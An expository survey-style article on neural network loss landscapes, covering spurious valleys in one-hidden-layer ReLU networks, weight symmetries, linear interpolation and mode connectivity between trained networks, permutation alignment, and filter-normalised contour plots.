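# Loss landscape visualisation and spurious valleys in one-hidden-layer neural networks

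## Loss surfaces, minima and valleys: the basic ideas

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters to bring the network's outputs close to those in a set of examples. The loss is a single number that measures how far off the outputs still are. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the parameters. Each setting of the parameters is like a point on a map, and the loss is the height of the ground there.

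One can plot the whole loss surface of a network with two parameters. Networks in use have thousands to trillions of parameters, so researchers study their loss surfaces indirectly. They plot the loss along a few chosen directions, prove theorems about small networks, or record what happens during training. Much of the theory concerns networks with a single hidden layer, which are simple enough to analyse but have most of the complications found in deeper networks.

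### Networks, losses and gradient descent

A neuron takes a list of input numbers x, forms a weighted sum w·x, and passes the result through a fixed function ρ, the activation function. The most common choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), ρ(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A one-hidden-layer network of width p applies p neurons to the same input and then takes weighted sums of their results. In matrix form it computes U·ρ(Wx), where W has one row of input weights for each neuron and U has one column of output weights for each neuron. With n inputs and m outputs the network has p(n + m) parameters, so 784 inputs (the pixels of a small image), 100 neurons and 10 outputs make 79,400. Practical networks usually add a constant, the bias, to each weighted sum. An extra input that always equals 1 has the same effect,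 and theorists often leave biases out.

The training loss of a network with parameters θ is its average error over a finite data set of N examples, L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), where ℓ might be the squared difference between the network's output and the correct one. The population loss is the expected error over the distribution that the data come from. It measures how well the network will do on new examples, and in practice one can only estimate it. A network with a very low training loss but a high population loss has overfitted.

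The training loss and the population loss are different functions of the same parameters, so a result about one need not hold for the other. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, cover both by writing the loss as an expectation over the data distribution. If that distribution is supported on N points, the expectation is a training loss.

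Gradient descent is the basic training method. At each step, it computes the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step in the opposite direction: θ ← θ − h∇L(θ), where h is the step size. The exact gradient requires a pass over all the data, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a small random batch at each step. These estimates are correct on average but individually noisy. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, show that on a simple bowl-shaped loss, SGD with a constant step size reaches the neighbourhood of the minimum and then keeps fluctuating there. Theorists often study gradient flow, the smooth curve that gradient descent traces in the limit of infinitely small steps.

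These methods all use only local information about the loss. This is not a handicap on a convex function, whose graph between any two points never rises above the line segment joining them, because every local minimum of such a function is also global. The squared error is convex in the network's outputs, but the outputs depend on products of weights and on ρ, so the loss is generally not convex in the parameters.

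### Minima, saddles and curvature

A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. A global minimum has the lowest loss anywhere. A point is a local minimum if no point in some small neighbourhood of it has a lower loss, and it is strict if every other point in that neighbourhood has a higher loss. Otherwise it is flat, and one can move away in at least one direction without changing the loss. A local minimum is spurious if its loss is higher than that of a global minimum. A saddle point is a critical point where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

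The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, helps distinguish minima, maxima and saddles. Its eigenvalues at a critical point are the curvatures of the surface there. If all of them are positive, the point is a strict local minimum. If any is negative, it is a saddle or a maximum. If none is negative but some are zero, the Hessian alone does not determine the type. Zero eigenvalues are very common in neural networks, largely because of symmetry.

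### Two symmetries

Different parameter settings can give the same function and therefore the same loss. In a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, there are two standard ways to move from one such setting to another.

The first is permutation. Neurons have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with their input and output weights, leaves the output unchanged. If all p neurons differ, every setting of the weights has p! copies, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) extends this count to deeper networks by multiplying the factorials of the layer widths.

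The other symmetry is scaling. For any c > 0, ReLU satisfies ρ(cz) = cρ(z), so multiplying a neuron's input weights by c and dividing its output weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. Unlike permutation, scaling is continuous, so varying c gradually traces a curve of equivalent networks. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that continuous symmetries turn a single minimum into a connected set of minima, while discrete ones such as permutation produce separate copies of it. Scaling symmetry depends on the activation function. A network with the S-shaped tanh function has only a sign flip instead.

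Venturi and colleagues point out that ReLU networks have no strict minima, because one can rescale a neuron's weights from any setting without changing the loss. (If a neuron's weights are all zero, rescaling does nothing, but one can then change its input weights freely because its output weight is zero.) Scaling also makes curvature hard to interpret. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, note that one can rescale the weights of a ReLU network to alter the curvature at will without changing the network's output. Some of the flatness in a loss surface thus comes from the way the weights encode the function, a point that *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) makes for these two symmetries. Plots of the landscape have to correct for this, and filter normalisation is the usual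 attempt.

### Valleys and descending paths

If strict minima do not exist, searching for strict spurious minima is not much use, so Venturi and colleagues study spurious valleys, which can be defined even where the loss is flat. The sublevel set at height c contains every parameter setting with loss at most c. If the landscape were flooded up to height c, the sublevel set would be everything under water, which might form one lake or several. A spurious valley is a connected component of a sublevel set, or one of these lakes, that contains no global minimum.

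A network with one ReLU neuron, u·ρ(wx), and two data points is enough to produce one. Let the correct output be 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = −1. When w is positive the neuron responds only to the first point, and the best average squared error it can reach is 2. When w is negative it responds only to the second, and the best is ½. To get from one side to the other w has to pass through zero, where the network outputs nothing and the loss is 2.5. Flood the terrain to any height from 2 up to just under 2.5 and the region with positive w is a lake of its own, with no global minimum in it. (By a theorem of Venturi and colleagues, a second neuron is enough to remove this valley.)

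Venturi and colleagues also give an equivalent definition that is often easier to use. A loss has no spurious valleys exactly when, from every starting point, there is a continuous path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises.

A valley is a connected component of the set of parameters where the loss is at most some value c, and it is spurious if it contains no global minimum. If every point can be joined to a global minimum by a continuous path along which the loss never increases, then there are no spurious valleys. The path from any point in a valley stays where the loss is at most c, and because it is continuous, it also stays in the same valley. The global minimum at the end of the path is therefore in that valley.

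For the other direction, suppose there are no spurious valleys and start at a point with loss c. Its lake at height c contains a global minimum, so some path leads there without exceeding c, though it may fall and rise again on the way. When the path first reaches some lower height, we can replace the rest of it with a path that never exceeds that height, because the lake there also contains a global minimum. Repeating this at lower and lower heights removes the climbs. The procedure could fail for a function with infinitely many ever-finer wiggles, but the squared error of a ReLU network on finitely many data points has none.

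It matters that the path ends at a global minimum. *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that even networks with no activation function have paths along which the loss keeps falling while the weights diverge to infinity, and that a descent method could follow such a path.

The absence of spurious valleys rules out strict spurious minima, because a strict minimum is by itself a connected component of the sublevel set at its height, and if it is not global, that component is a spurious valley. Flat spurious minima can still exist. For example, suppose the single ReLU neuron from before has just one data point, x = 1 with correct output 1, so that the loss is (1 − u·ρ(w))². Wherever w is negative, the neuron outputs zero and the loss is 1. Each of those points is a local minimum, since no nearby point has a lower loss, and each is spurious, since u = w = 1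 gives zero loss. From any of them, moving u to 1 leaves the loss unchanged, and then raising w through zero to 1 brings the loss down to 0 without it ever rising. This landscape therefore has no spurious valleys, even though half of it consists of spurious minima. Gradient descent started at one of these minima never moves, because the gradient there is zero.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) draw the same distinction in their survey, *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*. Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, refine it by separating plateaus with an edge where the loss decreases from plateaus surrounded by higher loss. Only the second kind traps a path along which the loss may not increase.

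### A worked example: (1 − w₁w₂)²

Without the activation, the loss for that single neuron becomes (1 − w₁w₂)². *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014) used this two-parameter function as a simple model of neural network training.

The partial derivatives of the loss (1 − w₁w₂)² are −2w₂(1 − w₁w₂) and −2w₁(1 − w₁w₂). Both are zero only when w₁w₂ = 1, where the loss is zero, and at the origin, where the loss is 1. At the origin the Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and −2 off it, so its eigenvalues are 2 and −2. The loss rises along (1, −1) and falls along (1, 1), so the origin is a saddle.

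The global minima form a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Moving along a branch applies the scaling symmetry, which multiplies w₁ by some factor and divides w₂ by the same factor. The loss stays constant, so the Hessian at each minimum has a zero eigenvalue in the direction of the branch. The other eigenvalue is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), even though the network computes the same function at both points.

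For a height c below 1, the loss is at most c when w₁w₂ lies between 1 − √c and 1 + √c. Both bounds are positive, so the weights must be both positive or both negative. The sublevel set therefore has two separate pieces, one around each branch. Each piece contains global minima, so neither is a spurious valley. At c = 1 the pieces join at the origin, and they stay joined at every greater height. The function therefore has no spurious valleys.

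The straight line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through the origin, where the loss is 1, so there is a barrier of height 1 between these two zero-loss solutions. Every continuous path between the two branches meets this barrier, because it must pass through a point where one weight is zero and the loss is therefore 1. Other barriers appear only because the path is straight. Between (2, ½) and (½, 2), which lie on the same branch, the midpoint has a loss of about 0.32, but the curve w₁w₂ = 1 joins them at zero loss. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the solutions of this example as one connected manifold, but they form two separate branches, each of which is connected.

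Adding a second neuron joins the two branches into one connected set of minima. The loss becomes (1 − w₁w₂ − w₃w₄)², which is zero whenever the two products sum to 1. Starting on one branch with w₃ = w₄ = 0, we can shrink w₁ and w₂ to zero while raising w₃w₄ to 1, then grow w₁ and w₂ back with their signs flipped while lowering w₃w₄ to 0. This path reaches the other branch, and the loss stays at zero throughout.

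### From the shape of the loss to training

Gradient descent follows only the local slope, so it can fail to reach a minimum even when a descending path exists from every point. In the example, gradient flow starting at (1, −1), where the loss is 4, stays on the line w₂ = −w₁ by symmetry and converges to the saddle at the origin, where the loss is 1. The bad starting points in this case form a single line, which a random start will almost surely miss.

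In *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024) show that gradient flow cannot reach the global minimum from some starting points, because it conserves one quantity for each ReLU neuron: the squared length of its input weights minus that of its output weights. If the network has a single output and a neuron's output weight starts out larger in magnitude than its input weight vector, the difference between the two squares cannot change, so the output weight can never reach zero or change sign. If a good fit needs the other sign, that neuron cannot supply it. Gradient descent with finite steps does not conserve the quantity exactly, which weakens the obstruction but does not obviously remove it.

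Conversely, training can go well on a landscape with spurious valleys if ordinary starting points never lead into them. So how much can one infer from the shape of the loss about where training goes?

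## Plots along a straight line between two sets of weights

Linear interpolation shows how the loss changes along the straight line between two parameter settings θ₀ and θ₁. It evaluates the loss at evenly spaced points (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α running from 0 to 1. The result is a curve however many parameters the network has, and each point takes one pass over the data. Researchers interpolate between the start and end of one training run, or between the ends of two separate runs.

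### From the start of training to the end

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the first use of these plots in 2014. Many people then suspected that local minima and saddle points made neural networks hard to train. Recording the loss during training could not settle the matter, because a long period of constant loss might mean a flat region, a local minimum or a slow detour around an obstacle. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore computed the loss over all the training examples along the line from the random initial weights θ₀ to the weights θ₁ at the end of SGD.

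They did this for seven models that performed well on the benchmarks of the day. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, they used fully connected networks with ReLU neurons, S-shaped sigmoid neurons and maxout neurons, which output the largest of several weighted sums. In every case the loss fell smoothly, and the curve was close to convex apart from a flat stretch near α = 0. For a ReLU network they also computed the loss at 200 points along the whole line, 200 in its first hundredth and 200 in its last, and found no small bumps. An LSTM (a recurrent network for sequences) trained on English text from the Penn Treebank gave the same kind of curve.

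Two models behaved differently. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had a wide but low barrier near initialisation, perhaps because its initial weights were too large. A generative model, the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, had a second minimum with high loss on the line, but SGD's path went far around it.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that SGD succeeds because "these tasks are relatively easy to optimize". But they cautioned that they had looked only at networks that perform well, and that extensive tuning may have selected those networks for being easy to optimize.

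Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the experiment on four image classifiers, with 100 points per line and three random seeds. The MNIST result was the same as in the original experiment. Two of the other networks were trained on CIFAR-10: VGG-16, a plain deep convolutional network, and ResNet-20, which has shortcut connections around its layers. Their loss stayed near its initial value for most of the line and dropped only close to the end. For the larger ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, 100 points were too few to detect any drop before the end. The loss hardly rose anywhere, so the curves were still roughly monotone, but a search along such a line would have almost no slope to follow.

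Frankle also started the line at later points in training. This changed little on MNIST. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20, a barrier appeared on the line to the final weights when it started from about iteration 16 of 62,560, and for ResNet-50 from about iteration 256 of 112,590. The barriers disappeared again when the line started after iteration 8,000 for VGG-16, 2,000 for ResNet-20 and 50,000 for ResNet-50. The line from initialisation may be a weak test for barriers. An untrained network has a high loss, so a barrier appears only if the loss along the line rises even higher.

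### When the curve stops being monotone

Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, measured how much the loss rises along a line instead of judging it by eye. A line is Δ-monotonic if, for any two points α₁ < α₂ on it, the loss at α₂ exceeds the loss at α₁ by less than Δ. The smallest such Δ is in effect the largest rise in loss from any point to a later one. It is zero when the loss never rises, a case they called monotonic linear interpolation.

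They trained many networks and sampled each line at 50 steps. The property held across different widths, depths, activation functions and initialisations. It often failed with large learning rates (the step size h), Adam and batch normalisation. Adam is an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, and batch normalisation rescales each neuron's activity using its mean and variance over a batch of examples. The table covers classifiers that reached a training loss below 0.1 on MNIST or on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and gives the share whose loss rose somewhere on the line. A dash means that no network reached that loss.

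| Training method | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch normalisation | 0% of 20 | 0% of 24 | 0% of 24 | 83% of 24 |
| SGD, no batch normalisation | 0% of 4 | 0% of 12 | 20% of 20 | 0% of 4 |
| Adam, batch normalisation | 17% of 24 | 83% of 24 | 100% of 16 | 100% of 4 |
| Adam, no batch normalisation | 0% of 24 | 0% of 12 | – | – |

Some cells contain only four networks, but combining Adam with batch normalisation has a large effect. Across the CIFAR-10 networks, the average smallest Δ was 0.016 with SGD and 0.626 with Adam. The networks whose loss was not monotone along the line trained without much difficulty, which is direct evidence against the idea that training works because the loss is monotone along that line.

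Lucas and colleagues also proved a sufficient condition for the squared error to fall all the way along the line. As α increases, the network's outputs trace a curve that ends at the correct answers, and the loss is the squared distance from the current outputs to that end point. The condition is that the curve turns through less than a right angle in total. Every later stretch of the curve then has a positive component along the current direction, so the outputs always move closer to the end point. In their experiments, the loss was more likely to rise somewhere along the line in networks whose output curves bent more or whose weights had moved further from initialisation.

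Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons to solve a differential equation, so the loss measures how badly the output violates the equation. They ran each combination of two forms of the loss and three scales of initial weights ten times, and the loss fell monotonically along the line in all 60 runs. They trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 and do not mention batch normalisation. Their result is consistent with that of Lucas and colleagues, who found that the loss fell monotonically for all 24 of their classifiers trained at that learning rate without batch normalisation.

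### Where the plateau comes from

A chain of r weights whose product should equal 1 gives a fairly simple explanation of the long flat stretch that Frankle found. On the line from all zeros to all ones, every weight equals α, so the product is αʳ and the squared error is (1 − αʳ)². Halfway along, the error has fallen from 1 to 0.56 for two weights, but only to 0.998 for ten.

*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang et al., 2022) showed that biases make the plateau appear in the error rate as well. Suppose a network with r layers starts from small weights and has biases only on its output. At position α on the line, the part of the output that depends on the input scales roughly as αʳ, while the biases scale as α. Halfway along the line, a ten-layer network's input-dependent part is at about a thousandth of its final size, while its biases are at half of theirs. The network therefore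 predicts the class with the largest bias for every input. Wang et al. proved that with k equally common classes, the error stays at exactly 1 − 1/k, the level of random guessing, over a stretch of the line that grows with depth.

Classes can end up with different biases even when they are equally common. Gradient flow changes a class's bias in proportion to the gap between how often the class occurs and the average probability the network assigns to it. Once the network has learned the first of ten classes, it gives that class all the probability on its own examples and still about a tenth on the others, so the average is higher than the class's frequency. That class's bias then falls, and the other nine rise. In the simplified model that Wang and colleagues analysed, the class learned last ends up with the largest bias. They also saw biases follow the order of learning in networks trained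 on two or three MNIST digits, though not always exactly.

They then tested the explanation on a ten-layer network for MNIST and on VGG-16 for CIFAR-100. Without biases, the error plateau was much shorter. It was also shorter when they kept the biases but interpolated them as αʰ for layer h, so that biases and weights grew at matching rates. Neither change affected the loss curve much. So the biases account for the flat error rate, while the flat loss comes from depth and small initial weights, as in the chain of weights above. Both plateaus were longer in deeper networks and with smaller initial weights, and training succeeded in every case.

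### What a monotone line shows

If the loss never rises along the line from a starting point to a solution, the line is a descending path. If the solution is also a global minimum, the starting point does not lie in a spurious valley. This conclusion applies only to that starting point, and a rise in loss between plotted points could go unnoticed.

A smooth loss curve along the line does not show that SGD followed the line. Goodfellow and colleagues measured how far SGD strayed from it for a maxout network on MNIST. They found that the line accounted for at least two thirds of the norm of the parameter vector throughout training, with the rest lying off the line. For a version of the same network trained on adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes), they also found a low but very steep obstacle that kept SGD in a narrow canyon away from the line. This obstacle was not visible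 in the smooth curve.

Training follows the line exactly in one special case. *The Accuracy Well* (2026), an analysis of linear networks, includes the case of a single layer with squared error and inputs that vary equally in all directions. The loss is then a round bowl, so the negative gradient always points at the minimum and gradient flow runs straight to it. The path generally bends if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, which stretches the bowl, or if the network has a second layer.

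Results with unrelated starting points further weaken the link between these curves and training. Lucas and colleagues joined 15 new random initialisations to the same trained solution and got the same kind of curve as from the true starting point, whether or not that curve was monotone. *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* (Vlaar and Frankle, 2021) reports the same result for an MNIST network. If a line from a point that training never visited looks just like the line from its true starting point, the curve reflects the surroundings of the solution rather than the path training took.

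Vlaar and Frankle also asked whether the curve predicts how good the trained network is. Their main subject was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, usually averaged over ten runs. The loss on the full line had a plateau, but when they interpolated a single block of layers and held the rest at their trained values, some blocks had barriers and others declined steadily. Starting from weights already trained on ImageNet removed the plateau and improved test accuracy, as one might expect if a smooth line meant an easy problem. Other changes broke the pattern:

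- Training on only part of the data made the loss fall monotonically, and test accuracy got worse.
- With weight decay (a small shrinkage of the weights at every step) of 0.0001, the loss fell monotonically. With 0.0005 it had a plateau, and test accuracy was at its highest.
- At fixed learning rates of 0.1 and 0.001 the loss fell monotonically. At 0.01 it did not, and that network was the most accurate of the three.

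The learning-rate result also conflicts with the suggestion that moving the weights far causes non-monotone lines, since the highest rate should move them furthest. The correlation that Lucas and colleagues found may still hold across optimisers, but it has exceptions. Vlaar and Frankle measured success by test accuracy rather than by how easily the training loss goes down, so their results are better evidence of the quality of the final network than of the difficulty of reaching it.

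Wang and colleagues constructed two functions showing that a monotone loss along the line is neither necessary nor sufficient for a function to be easy to minimise. One is f(x, z) = −T(x, x, x) + ‖x‖⁴ + z⁴, where T is a three-dimensional array of numbers. Minimising it is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists believe none exists. Yet from x = 0 and a large enough z, the loss along the line to the minimum is convex and decreasing, because the fall in z⁴ dominates the curve. The difficulty is in finding the right x, which whoever draws the line already knows. The other function is easy to minimise, but the loss along its line is not monotone.

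### Barriers between two trained networks

For two trained networks θₐ and θ_b, the usual measure is the barrier. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, give the standard definition:

B(θₐ, θ_b) = max over λ in [0, 1] of L(λθₐ + (1 − λ)θ_b) − [λL(θₐ) + (1 − λ)L(θ_b)].

The barrier between two networks is the greatest height of the loss, plotted along the straight line between their weights, above a straight line joining the loss values at the two ends. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is close to zero ("mode" here means a trained solution).

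There is usually a high barrier between two networks trained from different random starts. Goodfellow and colleagues saw one between two MNIST solutions. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, measured CIFAR-10 test errors of up to 90%, the same as random guessing, on the line between two VGG-16 networks. The worst errors were 80% between two ResNet-158s and 66% between two wide ResNets. Lucas and colleagues joined the initialisations and solutions of ten Fashion-MNIST classifiers in every combination and found barriers only between pairs of solutions, not between pairs of initialisations or between initialisations and solutions.

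The barrier is much lower when two networks share the early part of their training. Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, copied it at some epoch (one pass through the training data), and continued training the two copies with the data in different orders. Copies made at initialisation had a wide barrier of high error between them. The barrier was lower for copies made after one or two epochs, and only a small bump for copies made after 15. It appeared long before the copies had finished training.

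They also derived an estimate of the barrier from the two solutions alone. Expanding the loss to second order around each end gives a height at α of about α(1 − α)/2 · dᵀHd, where d is the difference between the solutions and H is an average of their Hessians. The estimated barrier therefore grows with the squared distance between the solutions and with the curvature along d. The estimates were roughly the right size for their networks, but the method assumes that the solutions are close together. In Singh and colleagues' toy loss, (θ − 1)²(θ + 1)², the curvature at both minima is 8 and the distance between them is 2, so the formula gives a barrier of 4, while the true height is 1.

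### Curved paths

A barrier on the straight line says nothing about other routes. In 2018 two groups independently looked for better ones, and both found them.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, borrowed a method from molecular physics. They place a chain of points on the straight line between two solutions and move each point downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that the points cannot slide down into the two ends. They respace the points repeatedly and add new ones wherever the loss between two neighbours is much higher than expected. Connecting one pair of solutions takes about as much computation as training the network once. For residual and similarly deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the paths had almost the same training loss as the solutions. Test loss was also nearly constant along the paths,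 and test error rose slightly.

Garipov and colleagues use a simpler method. They fix the two solutions as the ends of a curve with one adjustable middle point θ, either two straight segments that meet at θ or the smooth Bézier curve (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂. At each step they pick a random point t on the curve, compute the gradient of the loss there, and use it to adjust θ. A single bend was enough to connect pairs of VGG-16 networks and pairs of ResNets with nearly constant loss. The curves are not unique, since two runs between the same pair of VGG-16 networks gave bends 29.6 apart, when the ends were 50 apart.

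Garipov and colleagues showed that networks along such a curve compute different functions, so the curve does not merely apply the ReLU scaling symmetry, which would leave the function unchanged. They averaged the predictions of the network at one end with those of a network further along the curve. From about 40% of the way, this pair did as well as the two separately trained networks together. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard also found a high barrier on the straight line and a flat Bézier curve around it for their physics problems.

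Width seems to matter for small networks. According to Draxler and colleagues, Ballard and co-workers applied the chain method to a network with one hidden layer in 2016 and found that the high barriers present with three hidden neurons disappeared when they added more.

These paths connect good solutions to each other. They are not evidence against spurious valleys, because the search never starts from a run that got stuck at a high loss.

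### Permutation alignment and width

Part of the barrier between two networks comes from the arbitrary order of their neurons. For example, a network with two ReLU neurons can compute |x| as ρ(x) + ρ(−x), with input weights 1 and −1. Swapping the neurons changes the input weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Halfway between these two settings, both input weights are zero and the network outputs zero for every input.

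This led Entezari and colleagues to conjecture in 2022 that, as *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) words it, independently trained solutions lie in a single, approximately convex low-loss basin after suitable permutations. Ainsworth and colleagues supported the conjecture in 2023 with weight matching, which reorders the neurons of one network to bring its weights as close as possible to those of the other. According to Ito and colleagues, this brought the barrier close to zero only for very wide networks, such as a ResNet-20 with 32 times its normal width. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) credits Jordan and colleagues with finding that the neurons' activity can vary too little in the interpolated network even after alignment, and with a rescaling that repairs this. *Mode Connectivity Beyond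 Classifiers* (2026) names shared early training and alignment as the two settings in which linear connectivity commonly appears.

If the order of the neurons is the problem, fixing the order in advance should help. Some researchers try this by freezing a random part of each neuron's weights to stop the neurons from being interchangeable. Independently trained networks then sometimes connect linearly without alignment, but not always. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the data. Real inputs vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, so two neurons with different frozen weights may still be able to compute the same functions on those inputs. The order becomes fixed only if some neurons need much larger weights than others to compute a given function.

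In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of three widths, then paired and aligned them. They found that moving a short way from one network towards its aligned partner slightly improves test accuracy, so the most accurate point on the line is not where training stopped. At 16 times the normal width, moving a tenth of the way gained 0.18 percentage points on average. Smaller steps gained 0.12 points at 8 times the width and 0.05 at 4 times. The gain vanished when they moved the same distance in a random direction or towards a network they had not aligned.

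Ito and colleagues argue that sufficiently wide networks need no alignment. They averaged the weights of independently trained networks without aligning them. For a ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, the average was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals, against 5.1 points after weight matching. For a wide fully connected network on MNIST, accuracy fell by 0.5 points without alignment and about zero with it. They explain that in wide networks the two sets of weights hardly interfere, so layer ℓ of the mixture outputs about λ^ℓ times the first network's output plus (1 − λ)^ℓ times the second's. The averaged network then makes the same predictions as the two networks voting together. This depends on the weight matrices having low rank. When Ito and colleagues reduced weight decay, which raises the rank, the networks were no longer linearly connected.

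The factors λˡ also shrink the outputs, by a factor of about a thousand at the midpoint of a ten-layer network. Shrinking all the outputs equally leaves the predicted class unchanged but makes the probabilities more equal, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues get barriers near zero only after they rescale the outputs, with a factor fitted on a fifth of the test set. A ridge still separates the two networks in the original loss, which training minimises.

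## Plots over a plane: random directions and filter normalisation

A plot of the loss along a line between two networks doesn't show how the loss changes in other directions. To see the loss around a single solution, researchers plot it over a plane that passes through that solution. Goodfellow and colleagues made some plots of this kind in 2014, and many later contour maps follow the method that Li, Xu and colleagues gave in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017).

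### The recipe

1. Choose a centre θ*, normally the parameters at the end of training.
2. Draw two directions, δ and η. Each is a list of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, one number for every parameter.
3. Rescale each direction filter by filter: d_ij ← (d_ij / ‖d_ij‖) · ‖θ_ij‖. Here θ_ij holds the weights of filter j in layer i, d_ij is the matching part of the direction, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares.
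4. Compute f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη) at every point of a grid of values of α and β.
5. Draw contour lines through points of equal loss.

Step 3 is filter normalisation. In a convolutional network, a filter is a small block of weights that the network slides across the image. In a fully connected layer, it is the set of weights that feed one neuron, so the filters of U·ρ(Wx) are the rows of W and U. After the rescaling, setting α = 1 moves each filter by a distance equal to its own length, so the plot's axes measure change relative to filter length.

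There is no need to make δ and η perpendicular, because two random vectors with many entries are already nearly so. With n entries, the expected absolute cosine of the angle between them is roughly √(2/(πn)), which is about 0.003 for a network with 79,400 parameters.

Batch normalisation needs separate treatment because it adds a learned scale and shift, and running averages of each neuron's mean and variance. Li and colleagues leave all of these at their trained values when they perturb the weights. Chatzimichailidis, Pfreundt and colleagues (2019) get the same effect in *GradVis*, a software package for such plots, by setting those entries of the direction to zero. On a line between two solutions, however, the running averages must change along with the weights, or the ends of the line will not reproduce the losses of the two networks.

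Plotting the loss on a 51 × 51 grid takes 2,601 passes over the data, which for ResNet-56 took about an hour on four GPUs. For one network Li and colleagues used a 251 × 251 grid, with 24 times as many points. The points are independent, so they can be computed on separate machines. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Winning Lottery Tickets*, Bain (2021) reduced the computation by using fewer examples. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, the shape of the surface was already visible with 10 test images, and going from 1,000 to 3,000 changed little. With 250 images per point, Bain drew 22 plots on 125 × 125 grids in five and a half hours on one GPU.

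### Why the rescaling matters

A network with one ReLU neuron, u·ρ(wx), computes ρ(x) at both (u, w) = (1, 1) and (u, w) = (0.1, 10). If the target at x = 1 is 1, both settings fit it exactly. Adding 1 to w changes the output at (1, 1) to 2, a squared error of 1, but changes the output at (0.1, 10) to only 0.1 × 11 = 1.1, a squared error of 0.01. A plot of the loss against w would therefore make (0.1, 10) look far flatter. A plot against u would make it look far sharper, because adding 1 to u gives an error of 1 at (1, 1) and 100 at (0.1, 10).

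The disagreement disappears if each step is proportional to the weight it changes. If w grows by 10%, both networks output 1.1. Each weight in this example is a filter by itself, so filter normalisation moves w by α|w| and u by α|u|, up to sign, and the two plots coincide.

Li and colleagues describe multiplying a whole layer by 10 and dividing the next layer by 10, a change that filter normalisation fully corrects for. The correction is incomplete when only one neuron of a wider layer changes scale. Suppose a one-hidden-layer ReLU network has two hidden neurons and all four weights equal 1. Rescaling the first neuron to u₁ = 0.1 and w₁ = 10 leaves the function unchanged. But u₁ and u₂ feed the same output, so they form a single filter, whose length falls from √2 to about 1. A filter-normalised step that moves u₁ and u₂ equally, with α = 0.1, changes the first neuron's contribution at x =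 1 by 0.1 before the rescaling and by about 0.7 after it. Two settings of the weights can therefore compute the same function and still have different filter-normalised plots.

### Batch size and weight decay

Li and colleagues showed that plots without filter normalisation can mislead. They trained VGG-9, a nine-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10, once with batches of 128 images and once with batches of 8,192, about a sixth of the training set. They plotted the loss along the line through both solutions. The small-batch solution lay in a wide dip and the large-batch solution in a narrow one. This agreed with the popular view that small batches find flat minima and that flat minima generalise better.

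With weight decay turned on, the same experiment gave the opposite result, and the large-batch solution looked much flatter than the small-batch one. The small-batch network had the lower test error both times, so apparent sharpness did not track test error.

The size of the weights explains this. An epoch takes about 390 steps with batches of 128 and six or seven with batches of 8,192. Weight decay acts at every step, so it leaves the small-batch network with smaller weights. Without weight decay, the weights grow during training, and the small-batch network ends up with larger ones. With batch normalisation, the scale of the weights does not affect the function the network computes, but it does affect the plot, because moving a given distance raises the loss more when the weights are small.

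When Li and colleagues replotted each solution separately with filter normalisation, the differences became much smaller. The large-batch solutions, which had higher test errors, were now slightly sharper. The same pattern held for ResNet-56. With SGD and weight decay, its test error was 5.89% for batches of 128 and 10.59% for batches of 4,096; without weight decay, the errors were 8.26% and 13.93%.

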